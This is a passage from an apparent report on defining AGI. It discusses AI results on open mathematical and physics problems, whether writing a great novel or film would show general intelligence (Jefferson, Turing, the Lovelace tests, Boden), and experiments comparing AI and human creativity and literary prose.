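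These failures are weak evidence of what stronger systems could do. The makers of talkie thought it was the largest model of its kind, and their next goal was a model at the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. There may also be too few old texts to train a much better model. Most of the models in the table were trained only on English, while Einstein published in German and the mathematics of curved space he needed was largely in German, French and Italian. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system might fail because the historical data were inadequate and still make great discoveries with today's data.

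Researchers have looked for ways to avoid old libraries. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms and ask models to solve them. This is much cheaper, but a model may recognise a familiar idea under new words. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to know and checking whether it asks the right questions. Open problems remove the risk of a leaked answer, because nobody has solved them yet.

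### Open problems in mathematics

The best evidence of this kind comes from mathematics. Early in 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem 1196, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed and which had been open for about 60 years. According to Nautilus, the model supplied the main idea and leading mathematicians then verified it. In May AI disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture. Mullainathan, whose own experiment had shown poor results with gravity, called the disproof a real conceptual advance because the system had introduced some small new abstractions rather than relying on brute-force search. He added that the disproof still combined ideas from the existing literature.

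These results are evidence that AI can do more than repeat what it has read, but they are weaker evidence that it equals the best mathematicians. Erdős left hundreds of problems, and few people had seriously attempted some of them, so a problem's age is an unreliable guide to its difficulty. The Navier–Stokes problem is a much better test because it is famous and many experts have failed to solve it, but OpenAI's proposed solution still needed independent checking when the company announced it in September. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) also mentions a claim that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, another famous open problem. Such a claim deserves little weight until mathematicians have checked the proof.

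Even a correct proof would not be the kind of creativity that Hassabis wants, because Erdős chose his problems and other people posed the Navier–Stokes question. Giorgos Evangelopoulos, quoted by NewsNowGR, said that AI has been impressive at finding the needle after someone else has built the haystack and pointed out where to look. The best mathematicians also invent new subjects and decide which questions are worth asking, so a system could equal them at proving theorems and remain well behind them in these other abilities.

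### Meeting the standard in one field

In physics, too, AI models are better at solving problems than at finding them. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems. The physicists who wrote the problems estimated that a world-class expert would need almost a day for each. They first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were their own. But the problems called for known methods, and the models were worse at choosing an important question or deciding when to change direction.

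John Sous, a physicist at Yale, expects AI to do extremely well on any well-defined problem, however hard it is. In The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?*, he said that interesting physics begins with something confusing, and that building a model to explain it is a "very artistic" process. AI has advanced faster in mathematics partly because mathematicians can write proofs as code that a computer checks. A physical theory also has to agree with nature. General relativity accounted for the known discrepancy in Mercury's orbit, but its prediction that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian amount was not confirmed until the eclipse of 1919. If an AI system produced an equally good theory today, physicists might need years to confirm it.

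Fiction has neither kind of check. Benrimoh and colleagues limit their test to physics and mathematics because judges in those fields can show that two theories are equivalent. The researchers doubt that equivalence would mean much in art. A system trained on every book published before 1871 could meet the standard with a different novel as good as *Middlemarch*, but people would have to judge that novel without a known answer.

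Since a system may reach the best-human standard in mathematics first, supporters of the standard have to say how many fields they require. If one is enough, a system might qualify as AGI through mathematics even if its novels were poor. If they require every field, no human meets the standard. Amodei asks for "most relevant fields", which is more reasonable, but a system could satisfy that by excelling at biology, programming, mathematics and engineering while still writing mediocre novels. His "extremely good novels" would then be an example of what he expects from powerful AI rather than a requirement.

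## Whether a great novel or film requires general intelligence

Some people think a system that could write a great novel would also be able to do other things, because writing one requires knowing a good deal about work, money, love and death, and keeping hundreds of pages in mind. If they are right, one great novel would show that the system that wrote it had general intelligence.

### What novelists and film-makers have to do

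A novel of 100,000 words is fifty times as long as a story of 2,000, but keeping it consistent is much more than fifty times as hard. If the story contains 40 facts that have to agree, there are 780 pairs that could clash. A novel that introduces facts at the same rate has 2,000 of them and almost two million pairs. The facts in most pairs are unrelated, but the novelist has to notice the pairs that conflict, such as a letter that burns in chapter 3 and turns up in a drawer in chapter 30. The novelist also needs a plan, so that early scenes prepare for later ones.

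The characters in a great novel or film have to believe different things. A wife may know that her husband has lost his job, while he thinks she doesn't and leaves the house every morning in a suit. In his 2001 article *Is It Possible to Build Dramatically Compelling Interactive Digital Entertainment*, Bringsjord argues that compelling drama needs characters who can reason about what others believe about beliefs. He adds that first-rate fiction needs old themes such as betrayal and self-deception.

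Understanding a single literary image can require a lot of everyday knowledge. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, discusses the lines in which Macbeth describes sleep as knitting up a torn sleeve. To see why the image is apt, a reader must know that people knit to mend things as well as to make them, and that sleep does something similar for a worried mind. Boden wrote that no AI system then had the stock of concepts that any normal adult builds up over a lifetime. Language models have since learned many of these associations from text, so this obstacle is now much smaller.

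Writers also have to judge and revise their own drafts. Boden (1998), in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, expected evaluating new ideas to be harder for AI than producing them. Evaluating a draft includes noticing what is stale. Someone who has read no crime fiction may not realize that the detective who drinks too much is a cliché, and readers may be bored by a twist that would have surprised them a decade earlier.

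Writing fiction calls for a broad range of abilities. In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, Riedl (2014) lists several that a system needs to make up stories, including common sense, planning, skill with language and an understanding of what other people think and feel. But his list applies to stories of any quality. A mediocre novel about a family draws on most of the same kinds of knowledge as a great one, which mainly has more depth. A competent novel is therefore fairly good evidence of broad ability, and a great one may be only slightly better evidence.

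Novelists also choose what to write about. Someone who knows no mathematics can leave mathematicians out, and someone who can't cook can still describe a dinner. This makes a novel a poor test of general ability, because such a test should include questions the candidate didn't choose.

A film needs pictures, sound and performances as well as a story. At 24 frames a second, a two-hour film has 172,800 frames, and a face has to stay recognisable in every frame that shows it. Timing matters too, because a joke can fail if the shot lasts a fraction of a second too long. Actors have to convey what their lines leave out, and somebody has to make their work fit with the writer's, the composer's and the editor's.

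Hardly anyone does all the work of making a film alone, which makes film an odd test of general intelligence. A great director may be unable to write music or operate a camera. A system that made a great film by itself would be doing the work of a whole crew. But if separate programs supplied the script, the pictures and the music, and a person put them together, the film could be excellent even though none of the programs had general intelligence. Before we treat a film as evidence of general intelligence, we need to know whether a person or the system coordinated the work.

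### Jefferson's sonnet and Turing's reply

The idea of testing a machine by its art is almost as old as the electronic computer. In *The mind of mechanical man*, a lecture at the Royal College of Surgeons of England, the neurologist Geoffrey Jefferson (1949) refused to agree that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto out of "thoughts and emotions felt", rather than by a lucky arrangement of symbols, and know that it had written it. Jefferson set no standard of quality in this passage, so he would accept a clumsy sonnet if real grief had produced it. He would reject even a perfect one from a machine without feelings.

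Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, quoted the passage and replied that its argument, taken to the extreme, would mean that only the machine itself could know whether it thinks. By the same reasoning, none of us could know that anyone else thinks, a problem we normally avoid by "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He then imagined an oral examination of a machine that had written a sonnet containing Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner mentions Christmas, the machine replies that "a winter's day" means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss such answers as an easy contrivance.

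The oral examination tests general intelligence better than the sonnet does. A program might produce fourteen good lines from a narrow set of tricks, but the examiner can switch without warning to metre, the weather, flattery or Dickens. Turing also didn't require machines to write poetry. In another of his imagined conversations, the questioner asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge and the witness declines, saying it never could write poetry. Many people would say the same, so a machine can give that answer and still pass. Rapaport notes in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that people still dispute whether language models have passed Turing's test and what passing would show.

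In a 1960 postscript, Jefferson recalled Turing telling him that a machine would soon write a sonnet that another computer might enjoy, even if Jefferson couldn't understand it. Turing was probably half joking. Such a sonnet would not count toward the best-human standard, which depends on human readers.

### The two Lovelace tests

Ada Lovelace had raised a different doubt in 1843, writing that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing answered that machines often surprised him, because he seldom worked out everything that followed from his instructions. He also asked how anyone can be certain that their own original work didn't grow from a seed planted by teaching. The point about teaching is better, because a machine can surprise people without being original,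 just as a calculator can surprise someone who guessed the answer to a long multiplication wrongly.

Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, tried in 2001 to turn Lovelace's objection into a stricter test. They thought that Turing's test encouraged programmers to trick the judges. As Bringsjord sets out the conditions, a system passes if:

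1. it produces some output, such as a story;
2. it does so by a process that it can repeat, and not through a hardware fault;
3. its designers, or anyone with their knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it produced the output from its architecture, its stored knowledge and its core functions.

The designers may take months over their explanation, or even a year or two.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci had built a story-writing program called BRUTUS, which they hoped would compete with first-rate authors. Author and program would each receive one sentence, such as the opening of Kafka's *Metamorphosis*, and write a story of about 500 words. By Bringsjord's account, BRUTUS did not do very well, and it also failed the Lovelace Test. It could write "Hart's eyes were like big bleeding suns", for example, because its makers had given it a list of bizarre modifiers that included "bleeding" and a rule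 for using them in comparisons.

The test applies less clearly to a language model. Engineers can explain how they trained the model, but usually not why it chose one metaphor over another. If a model passes whenever they can't explain such choices, it could pass with a bad limerick, since none of the conditions concerns quality. No model could pass if a general account of the training counts as an explanation. Riedl reports the criticism that the test is unbeatable, because anyone able to build a system could eventually explain its output, if necessary by working out what data it must have learned from. In a 2020 interview with Mind Matters, an online publication about natural and artificial intelligence, Bringsjord agreed that surprising results from deep learning, the method behind language models, are not creativity. His reason was that engineers set up the learning in a premeditated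 and rigid way.

Making creativity depend on what designers know also has the strange consequence that a model could stop passing the test while still writing exactly the same stories. This would happen if engineers learned to trace every sentence to its causes inside the model.

Riedl's replacement, Lovelace 2.0, has no condition about the designers. It works as follows:

1. An evaluator chooses a type of work and any constraints that can go into ordinary language.
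2. A referee who is an expert on that type of work vetoes combinations that would be unrealistic for an average person.
3. The system makes the work.
4. The evaluator decides whether it is of the right type and meets the constraints.

Riedl's example is a love story in which aliens abduct the boy and his girlfriend has to save the world with the help of a talking cat. According to Riedl, no story generator could pass the test in 2014. Current language models routinely write stories like this.

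To compare systems, each evaluator sets one constraint, then two, then three, and stops at the first failure. If a system first fails three evaluators at 4, 7 and 10 constraints, it has passed 3, 6 and 9 tests, an average of 6. Riedl's formula averages the numbers of the failed tests, so it gives 7, which is one too many. Riedl accepts that no particular score marks the point where a system becomes intelligent. *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, objects that the test needs a great deal of human work.

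Riedl's test ignores beauty and requires nothing better than an average unskilled person could make. It therefore applies the typical-human standard to creative work and would be a poor measure of greatness. A great novelist who ignored half of the evaluator's instructions would score lower than a mediocre writer who followed them all.

### Ideas new to their maker and ideas new in history

Boden defines creativity as the ability to generate novel and valuable ideas, and distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically creative, or P-creative, if it is new to the person who has it, even if others have had it before. It is historically creative, or H-creative, if no one has had it before. If a child works out alone that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, the idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because others worked it out first.

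Ordinary adults are P-creative all the time, for instance when they make a witty remark or sing a new song to a sleepy baby. The typical-human standard requires this everyday P-creativity. The best-human standard requires H-creativity, but it must also require value, because historical novelty is common. Most paragraphs people write have never existed before, and few are worth rereading. Most of the difficulty in writing a great novel is in making it valuable.

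The distinction is hard to apply to language models. A model that has read thousands of geometry books can't do what the child did. A large model has read so much published work that an idea new to it will often be new in print too. Applied strictly, the typical-human standard would therefore be harder for a model to meet than for a person. Testers can reduce this problem by setting tasks about private or invented matters, such as writing a joke about a rule the testers have just made up.

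Boden also passes on a warning from the AI researcher Seymour Papert against "the superhuman human fallacy", the mistake of saying that AI has failed because it can't match the heights of human intelligence, which most people can't match either. Papert was advising researchers to understand everyday thinking before exceptional thinking, so his warning doesn't settle what "AGI" should mean. Boden herself thinks that Shakespeare drew on the same associative memory as everyone else, and seemingly had more associations or subtler criteria for judging them. If so, a system with everyday creativity already has much of what a great writer uses, though it could still take a long time to match one.

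### What a great work would show about its maker

Painting has some good examples of narrow systems that do well in one art. The artist Harold Cohen began developing the drawing program AARON in the late 1960s, and major galleries around the world have shown its work. Boden quotes him as saying, "I am a first-class colorist. But AARON is a world-class colorist." Cohen was not an impartial judge of his own program, and colour is only one part of painting. But AARON only made pictures, so if Cohen was even roughly right, excellence in part of an art doesn't require general intelligence.

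Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, asked 46 people with a background in cognitive or computer science to tell pictures by a more recent system, OpenAI's DALL-E 2, from those of human artists. Under some conditions they did no better than chance. They also rated AI pictures as highly as human ones, although the ratings covered only four pictures, and one of the two AI pictures came from another program. The comparison probably favoured the machine, because Gajewska used pictures that OpenAI had chosen to post, then found human pictures that resembled them. Gajewska takes the results as a sign of creative intelligence. But DALL-E 2 can't hold a conversation or check a bill, so the results are also evidence of how far a system can get in one art without being general.

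Novels are a harder case because novelists write about almost everything that people do. Readers have preferred short passages by models fine-tuned (trained further) on chosen books to passages by trained writers. But these models began as general language models, so they don't show that a narrow system could write well. Chess gives a reason for caution about inferring general intelligence from a great novel. Many people once expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat a world chess champion, but Deep Blue did it and could do nothing else. The inference from a novel is also based on experience of people, and a machine may reach the same result in another way.

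It is clearer that someone can have general intelligence without having written a great novel. A bus driver does, and so do many people at the top of other fields. Boden names Alan Turing as someone who did revolutionary work in mathematics, cryptography and theoretical biology, among other subjects, but he is not known for a novel. But an adult who could never think of a new excuse, or of another way home when snow blocked the road, would seem to lack something that general intelligence includes, so AGI probably needs everyday P-creativity.

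A great novel would still be evidence of general intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is equally likely to be general or narrow, and that 10% of general systems and 1% of narrow ones can write a great novel. If the system writes one, the probability that it is general rises from 50% to about 91%. If it can't, the probability falls only to about 48%, because most general systems would have failed too. The 91% figure depends heavily on how many narrow systems could succeed. If 5% of them could, success would raise the probability to only 67%. Narrow systems mastered chess, which many people once thought required general intelligence, so nobody should be very confident that the true percentage is low.

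If AGI is defined by generality, writing a great novel is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. Testers could get stronger evidence by asking for a second novel on a subject they chose, so that the system couldn't avoid what it didn't know, and by probing both books with questions like those of Turing's examiner. But much of the evidence would then come from the system's answers, and a system that had written only a decent novel might answer just as well.

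### Whether the maker has to feel or intend anything

None of this would have satisfied Jefferson, who cared about what went on inside the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly separates the question of what makes a product creative from questions about the process, such as whether it must express the creator's agency. Many philosophers think it must. Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), in *Creativity Reconsidered*, discuss the philosopher Berys Gaut's example of someone who accidentally knocks over some paints, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful and original picture. Gaut says this person wasn't creative, because the picture was pure luck. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, also argue that something is creative only if the right kind of process produced it. One of their reasons is that calling people creative praises them, and we don't praise people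 for what they aren't responsible for.

Pearson and colleagues think that intention is good evidence of creativity but isn't necessary for it. They regard creativity as an ability to produce things that are new, valuable and surprising. This explains well why spilling paint isn't creative, since the person who knocked it over couldn't repeat the result. The Lovelace Test also rules out the spill without mentioning intention, because it requires a repeatable process.

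Pearson and colleagues also point out that the phrase "creative AI" has become much more common in books since about 2017 and has been rising in the news too. This is weak evidence of what people believe. As the researchers concede, some writers who use the phrase may be denying that AI is creative, and others may be commenting on the debate without taking a side.

Writing a long novel requires intention in one sense, because the writer has to follow a plan, compare the draft with it and revise one or the other. A system can do this by storing the plan and checking each chapter against it. Nobody has shown that it would have to be conscious to do so.

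Experience may be harder to do without. Stephen Crane had never seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, a novel about a frightened soldier in the American Civil War, so a novelist can learn about some experiences from other people's accounts. But Crane had presumably been frightened of something. A language model has read countless accounts of fear and, as far as anyone knows, has never felt any. Those accounts may be enough, given how much people have written about their feelings, but the best passages may depend on things nobody has written down yet, which a writer can find only by having felt them. If a system without feelings wrote a great novel, that would be strong evidence that the accounts are enough.

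Some readers would care less about a novel written by a machine, even if they admired it, because they want to hear from someone who has lived. That preference is reasonable, but it isn't a measure of ability. A flawless copy of a Rembrandt is worth far less than the original, however skilled the copyist. A definition of AGI that required a human life behind the work would exclude every machine, no matter how intelligent.

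## Experiments comparing AI originality and short prose with people

Researchers have compared the originality of AI models with that of the general public and of trained writers. Studies with the public use tasks that take a few minutes, such as naming unrelated words or listing uses for a brick, and are relevant to the typical-human standard. In studies with trained writers, judges choose between passages without knowing who or what wrote them. These studies come closer to the best-human standard, although the passages in the most informative experiment are no longer than 450 words.

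### Naming ten unlike words

In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task. Psychologists use this task as a quick test of divergent thinking, in which participants name ten nouns that differ as much as possible in meaning and use.

A computer scores the answers by semantic distance, a measure of how unrelated two words are. A program called GloVe represents each word as a vector, a long list of numbers calculated from the words that appear near it in a huge collection of text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", have vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, and the distance between the words is 100 × (1 − cosine).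 The score is the average distance across the 21 pairs formed by the first seven valid words.

In an example with invented figures, someone names only "cat", "dog" and "algebra". The cosine is 0.8 for cat and dog and 0.1 for the other two pairs, so the distances are 20, 90 and 90, and their average gives a score of about 67. Replacing "dog" with "thunder", which has a cosine of 0.2 with "cat" and 0.1 with "algebra", raises the score to about 87. Real scores usually fall between 50 and 100.

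The participants were English speakers, mostly American, split equally between men and women and across five age groups. They had heard of the test through the news, social media or friends, so they may have been keener on such puzzles than the average adult. Each model did the task 500 times, in a new conversation each time. OpenAI's GPT-4 beat the human average and Google's GeminiPro roughly equalled it, while GPT-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did worse than the original. In a wider set of models released up to June 2025, several beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people, let alone the top quarter or tenth.

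A model can outscore most people and still fall short of the top half's average, because that average lies well above the median. If scores follow a bell curve, a model has to outscore about 79% of people to reach the average of the top half, about 90% to reach that of the top quarter, and about 96% to reach that of the top tenth. On its most random setting, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was higher than 72% of the human scores but below the top half's average.

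Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also picked the top groups by their scores on this task. Some of those people got lucky and would probably score lower on a second attempt, whereas the models' averages include all their valid lists. Retesting the top scorers would be fairer, and the best people might well stay ahead, but probably by less.

The models repeated words across lists far more than people did. GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%, and GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. This repetition doesn't affect the score, which is calculated separately for each list. When the researchers made GPT-4's choice of words more random, its lists became more varied and its scores rose, which suggests that it had not simply memorised a good answer.

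### What a word list says about writing

People who do well on the task also tend to do well on other tests of creativity, but this may not be true of machines. A short program with access to GloVe's vectors could find seven words that outscore nearly everyone's, yet it could not write a sentence. Language models do not look up these vectors, so their scores are more impressive than the program's would be. Still, the task does not test much of what a novelist must do, such as creating characters, putting words in order, and judging when a less distant word is better.

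Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues therefore also had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a smaller model called Vicuna write haikus, film synopses of up to 50 words and stories of up to 200. The main measure, Divergent Semantic Integration, averages the differences in meaning between words as they are used in the text. Human haikus and synopses scored higher than the models'. The experiment included no human stories, so it did not compare the models with people on the form closest to a novel.

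A second measure rates how little a text repeats itself, by checking how far a computer can compress it. People scored higher on haikus, and the models scored higher on synopses. The human haikus may have scored higher partly because people seem to have followed the tradition of writing about nature less strictly than the models did. The human texts came from a poetry website and a film database, so their writers probably had more practice than the average adult. Above all, these measures do not assess whether anyone would enjoy reading the texts.

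### Other tests of originality and the effect of model size

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026) reviewed research published up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person on divergent thinking in most comparisons. The advantage ranged from about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average model answer would beat about 69% of people at the low end and more than 99% at the high end.

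Part of the range comes from how researchers handle the number of ideas. Someone who lists fifty uses for a brick is more likely to include an original one than someone who lists five, and fatigue doesn't limit how many a model lists. When researchers limited a model in advance to the number of ideas people gave, its advantage was moderate. Many of the tests are also old enough that they may have been in the models' training data, so Huang and colleagues treat the measured advantages as upper limits.

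They also describe an experiment in which ChatGPT-4 and people interpreted ambiguous abstract figures. The model's interpretations were more varied on average, but judges rated people's interpretations as more creative, and the best human answers beat the best AI answers on both variety and creativity. Models did less well on tasks that need a sustained story. In one study, people added more new material when retelling a story than ChatGPT did.

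Building larger models may not be enough to close the gap. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, gave the ten-word task to 35 models ranging from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters. A tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 1.5 points on average, less than a quarter of the standard deviation among the 26,585 people in the reference sample. The gains shrank as the models grew. The pattern held when the researchers left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

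They found similar diminishing returns when the models wrote plot summaries for 250 films from their titles and release years. But the films were real, so a good summary would be faithful to the film, which makes the task a weak test of invention. Developers can also change things other than a model's size. In the experiment with trained writers, a model improved greatly after further training on the right books.

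### Trained writers against three models

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, recruited 28 writers aged 25 to 35. All but one were studying for, or had completed, a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) at a leading American writing programme, and the other had a background in English at doctoral level. The experiment went as follows:

1. With five doctoral students in English, the researchers chose 50 acclaimed authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, and a passage by each as the model for an imitation.
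2. Each writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what happens in the chosen passage. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 excerpts of 200 to 450 words.
3. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed the same instructions, and each wrote one excerpt per author.
4. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the author's complete works. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the contents of each, and trained it to turn the description back into the passage. They left out the passage chosen for imitation.
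5. Judges read a human excerpt and an AI excerpt with the same content and chose the better written one. In a separate comparison, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style.

The 28 writers served as expert judges, though never of their own work, and 131 college-educated people served as lay judges. Three experts and five lay judges assessed each pair, and the majority decided. When the models had only a prompt, the experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of pairs. After fine-tuning, they preferred the AI writing in 62.2%. The lay judges preferred the AI writing in 56% of pairs before fine-tuning and 68.9% after. The 56% figure is too close to half to show a clear preference, although the abstract says that lay judges consistently preferred AI.

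Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, describe a preregistered study, with hypotheses and methods recorded in advance. It appears to use the same human and AI excerpts and the same expert judgments, because the numbers of writers and pairs, the ethics approval and the expert agreement figures all match, so the expert results should count only once. The main addition is a much larger group of 516 college-educated general readers, about twenty of whom assessed each pair.

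The preregistered study also counts each judgment separately instead of taking the majority verdict on each pair. It reports most results as odds ratios, which the last two columns below convert to percentages.

| Share choosing the AI text | Experts, by majority | 131 lay judges, by majority | Experts, single judgments | 516 general readers, single judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 17% | 56% | 27% | 57% |
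| Prompted, style | 28% | 47% | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 62% | 69% | 58% | 70% |
| Fine-tuned, style | 81% | 80% | 74% | 80% |

A majority vote can make a moderate preference look stronger. If each of three judges independently has a 58% chance of choosing the AI text, the majority will choose it about 62% of the time. The experts had a real but modest preference for the fine-tuned writing, with an uncertainty range of about 52% to 63%. This result depends on only 30 AI excerpts, each compared with three human ones. Their preference for its style was much stronger. With more readers, the general public's slight preference for the quality of prompted AI writing also became statistically clear.

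Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing features of AI writing that experts recognised and disliked. Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose excerpts that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-written. Clichés accounted for only about 16% of this effect.

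### What the trained writers' defeat means

The original authors did not compete because judges might have recognised their published passages, which the researchers used only as a reference for style. The fine-tuned model beat early-career writers at imitating Marilynne Robinson or Kazuo Ishiguro, which is a much weaker result than beating the novelists themselves. The early-career writers were still a strong group, since nearly all had published fiction in literary magazines and some have since signed contracts with major publishers. But Chakrabarty and Dhillon concede that these writers may not have been especially good mimics.

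The writers also had less material to prepare with, working from 20 samples while the fine-tuned model had trained on everything the imitated author had published. They could choose whom to imitate and had no deadline, but they were paid $75 an excerpt, and one later said the task had felt partly like paid labour. A writer who had spent a year with the same books might have done better. This difference in preparation matters more for comparing how efficiently people and models learn than for judging the finished excerpts.

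The model also had little to invent. In the example for Ottessa Moshfegh, the instructions supply the characters, the events, the narrator's feelings and the final image of a woman leaping from a burning tower. Writing the sentences still takes a large part of literary skill, but Moshfegh had already decided what was worth writing about. The excerpts were too short to test whether a plot stays coherent or a character develops. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say their results do not extend to long works.

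With those limits, the experiment is good evidence that a model can write a page of literary prose that trained readers like as much as the work of promising young writers. No ordinary adults wrote excerpts, but it would be surprising if they had done better than the MFA writers, whose excerpts general readers rated slightly below those of the prompted models for quality. Models from 2024 therefore seem to write short prose much better than the typical person.

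### Why experts and general readers disagreed

Every judge had to explain each choice in a few sentences. Lay judges often praised writing that flowed well, was organised or was easy to follow, and called it moving or beautiful without saying how it achieved the effect. David Foster Wallace is famous for long sentences, but one lay judge who read an imitation of him asked why the sentences were "so unbearably long". Experts wrote longer explanations with more quotations. They discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images, and they marked down passages that explained too much.

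The experts also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the experts scored 0.41 on the quality of the prompted excerpts and 0.67 on the fine-tuned ones. The 516 general readers scored 0.08 and 0.12, so their average preference for AI was a slight one among people with very different tastes.

The experts' agreement is a reason to take their judgment seriously, but it may partly reflect their shared training. One writer compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of MFA programmes. Another, after learning that a model had written a preferred excerpt, worried about having judged mainly on readability. Several said in interviews that they no longer trusted their ability to recognise good writing, and some began to think its value lay in the process of writing or the author's intention.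 But the best-human standard concerns what a system can produce, so the experts' blind judgments are better evidence than their later doubts.

General readers may still be the right judges for some purposes, since they buy most books. They may prefer a novel that is easy to follow to a difficult one that impresses experts, so an AI novel could sell well even if experts found it poor. Anyone who reports that "people prefer AI writing" needs to say which people, and whether the model was fine-tuned.

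### Tests of newer models

The three models in the experiment with trained writers are now several generations old, and comparisons of newer ones with people have been less thorough. More than 86,000 readers took a quiz that the New York Times published in March 2026. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% preferred the AI passages to the human ones. But Anthropic's Claude had chosen the human passages and then written its own versions. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) objects that some of the human samples were not especially good and that readers of American poetry would immediately recognise one of them. FlowingData (2026) adds that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now.

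*Human vs. LLM Creativity* (Yang, Xin and colleagues, 2026) compared people's writing with that of GPT-5, released in August 2025. It assessed originality separately from effectiveness, which includes coherence and keeping to the task. GPT-5 was more effective throughout, but people were more original in demanding creative fiction.

Other tests of recent models don't compare them with people. *POLARIS* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and smaller models on long stories, using AI models as judges. GPT-5.4 was one of the models tested and also the judge on three of the measures. Such rankings may help developers, but they don't show how the stories compare with a novelist's. Repeating the experiment with trained writers, using a current model that invents its own plots, would be far more informative.

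### How much AI stories resemble one another

Repetition across stories is one of the clearest weaknesses of AI fiction, but judges in a blind comparison of two passages cannot detect it because they see only one AI text at a time. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four current models, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Of these, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, which include characters' names, places and professions. A reader might like one story about Elias and his lighthouse, but would be less impressed after reading many like it.

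AI stories tend to have similar plots as well as similar wording. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) compared stories people had posted on an online forum with stories ten models wrote from the same prompts. The AI stories were more alike than the human ones, according to both human judges and three automatic methods. The most advanced models tended towards a generic story that was close to many individual human stories, but their stories lacked the variety of the human collection. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their choice of words more random, did little to increase the variety. *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) also reports very similar plots from popular Chinese models, but its experiment was small.

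The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, since a thousand human stories usually come from many people, and a single prolific novelist also returns to the same themes and settings. But repetition by a single author can't explain why models from four organisations use the same few names and places. Researchers are still checking how much of the resemblance comes from the prompts and measurements, which is the subject of *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026).

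The models do differ in style. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that, on a collection of texts by 34 models, leading models can recognise AI prose about as well as specialised detectors and can name the company whose model wrote it. For example, they associate Google's Gemini with clichés and invented quotations. A model can therefore have a recognisable style even if its stories are much the same as its competitors'.

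AI prose also tends to be predictable from one word to the next. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next word in stories from The New Yorker and writing workshops, and in the models' own continuations of those stories. Uncertainty was much lower in the continuations. Some gap is expected, because models tend to choose words to which they assign a high probability. A story can also be surprising even if its wording is predictable, so this is weaker evidence of unoriginality than the repeated plots.

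The cause of the sameness is uncertain. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* found the 11 words in only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories used in the later training of one open model. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) links the loss of variety to post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that predicts text into a helpful assistant. The two findings are compatible, since post-training could reward a safe kind of story without showing the model many examples of it.

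If post-training makes language models' writing sound the same, this sameness may not be a permanent limit. The fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o wrote in 30 different styles, and their writing lost most of the signs of AI authorship. But these styles came from 30 human authors, and researchers have not yet shown that a model can develop an equally distinctive voice of its own.

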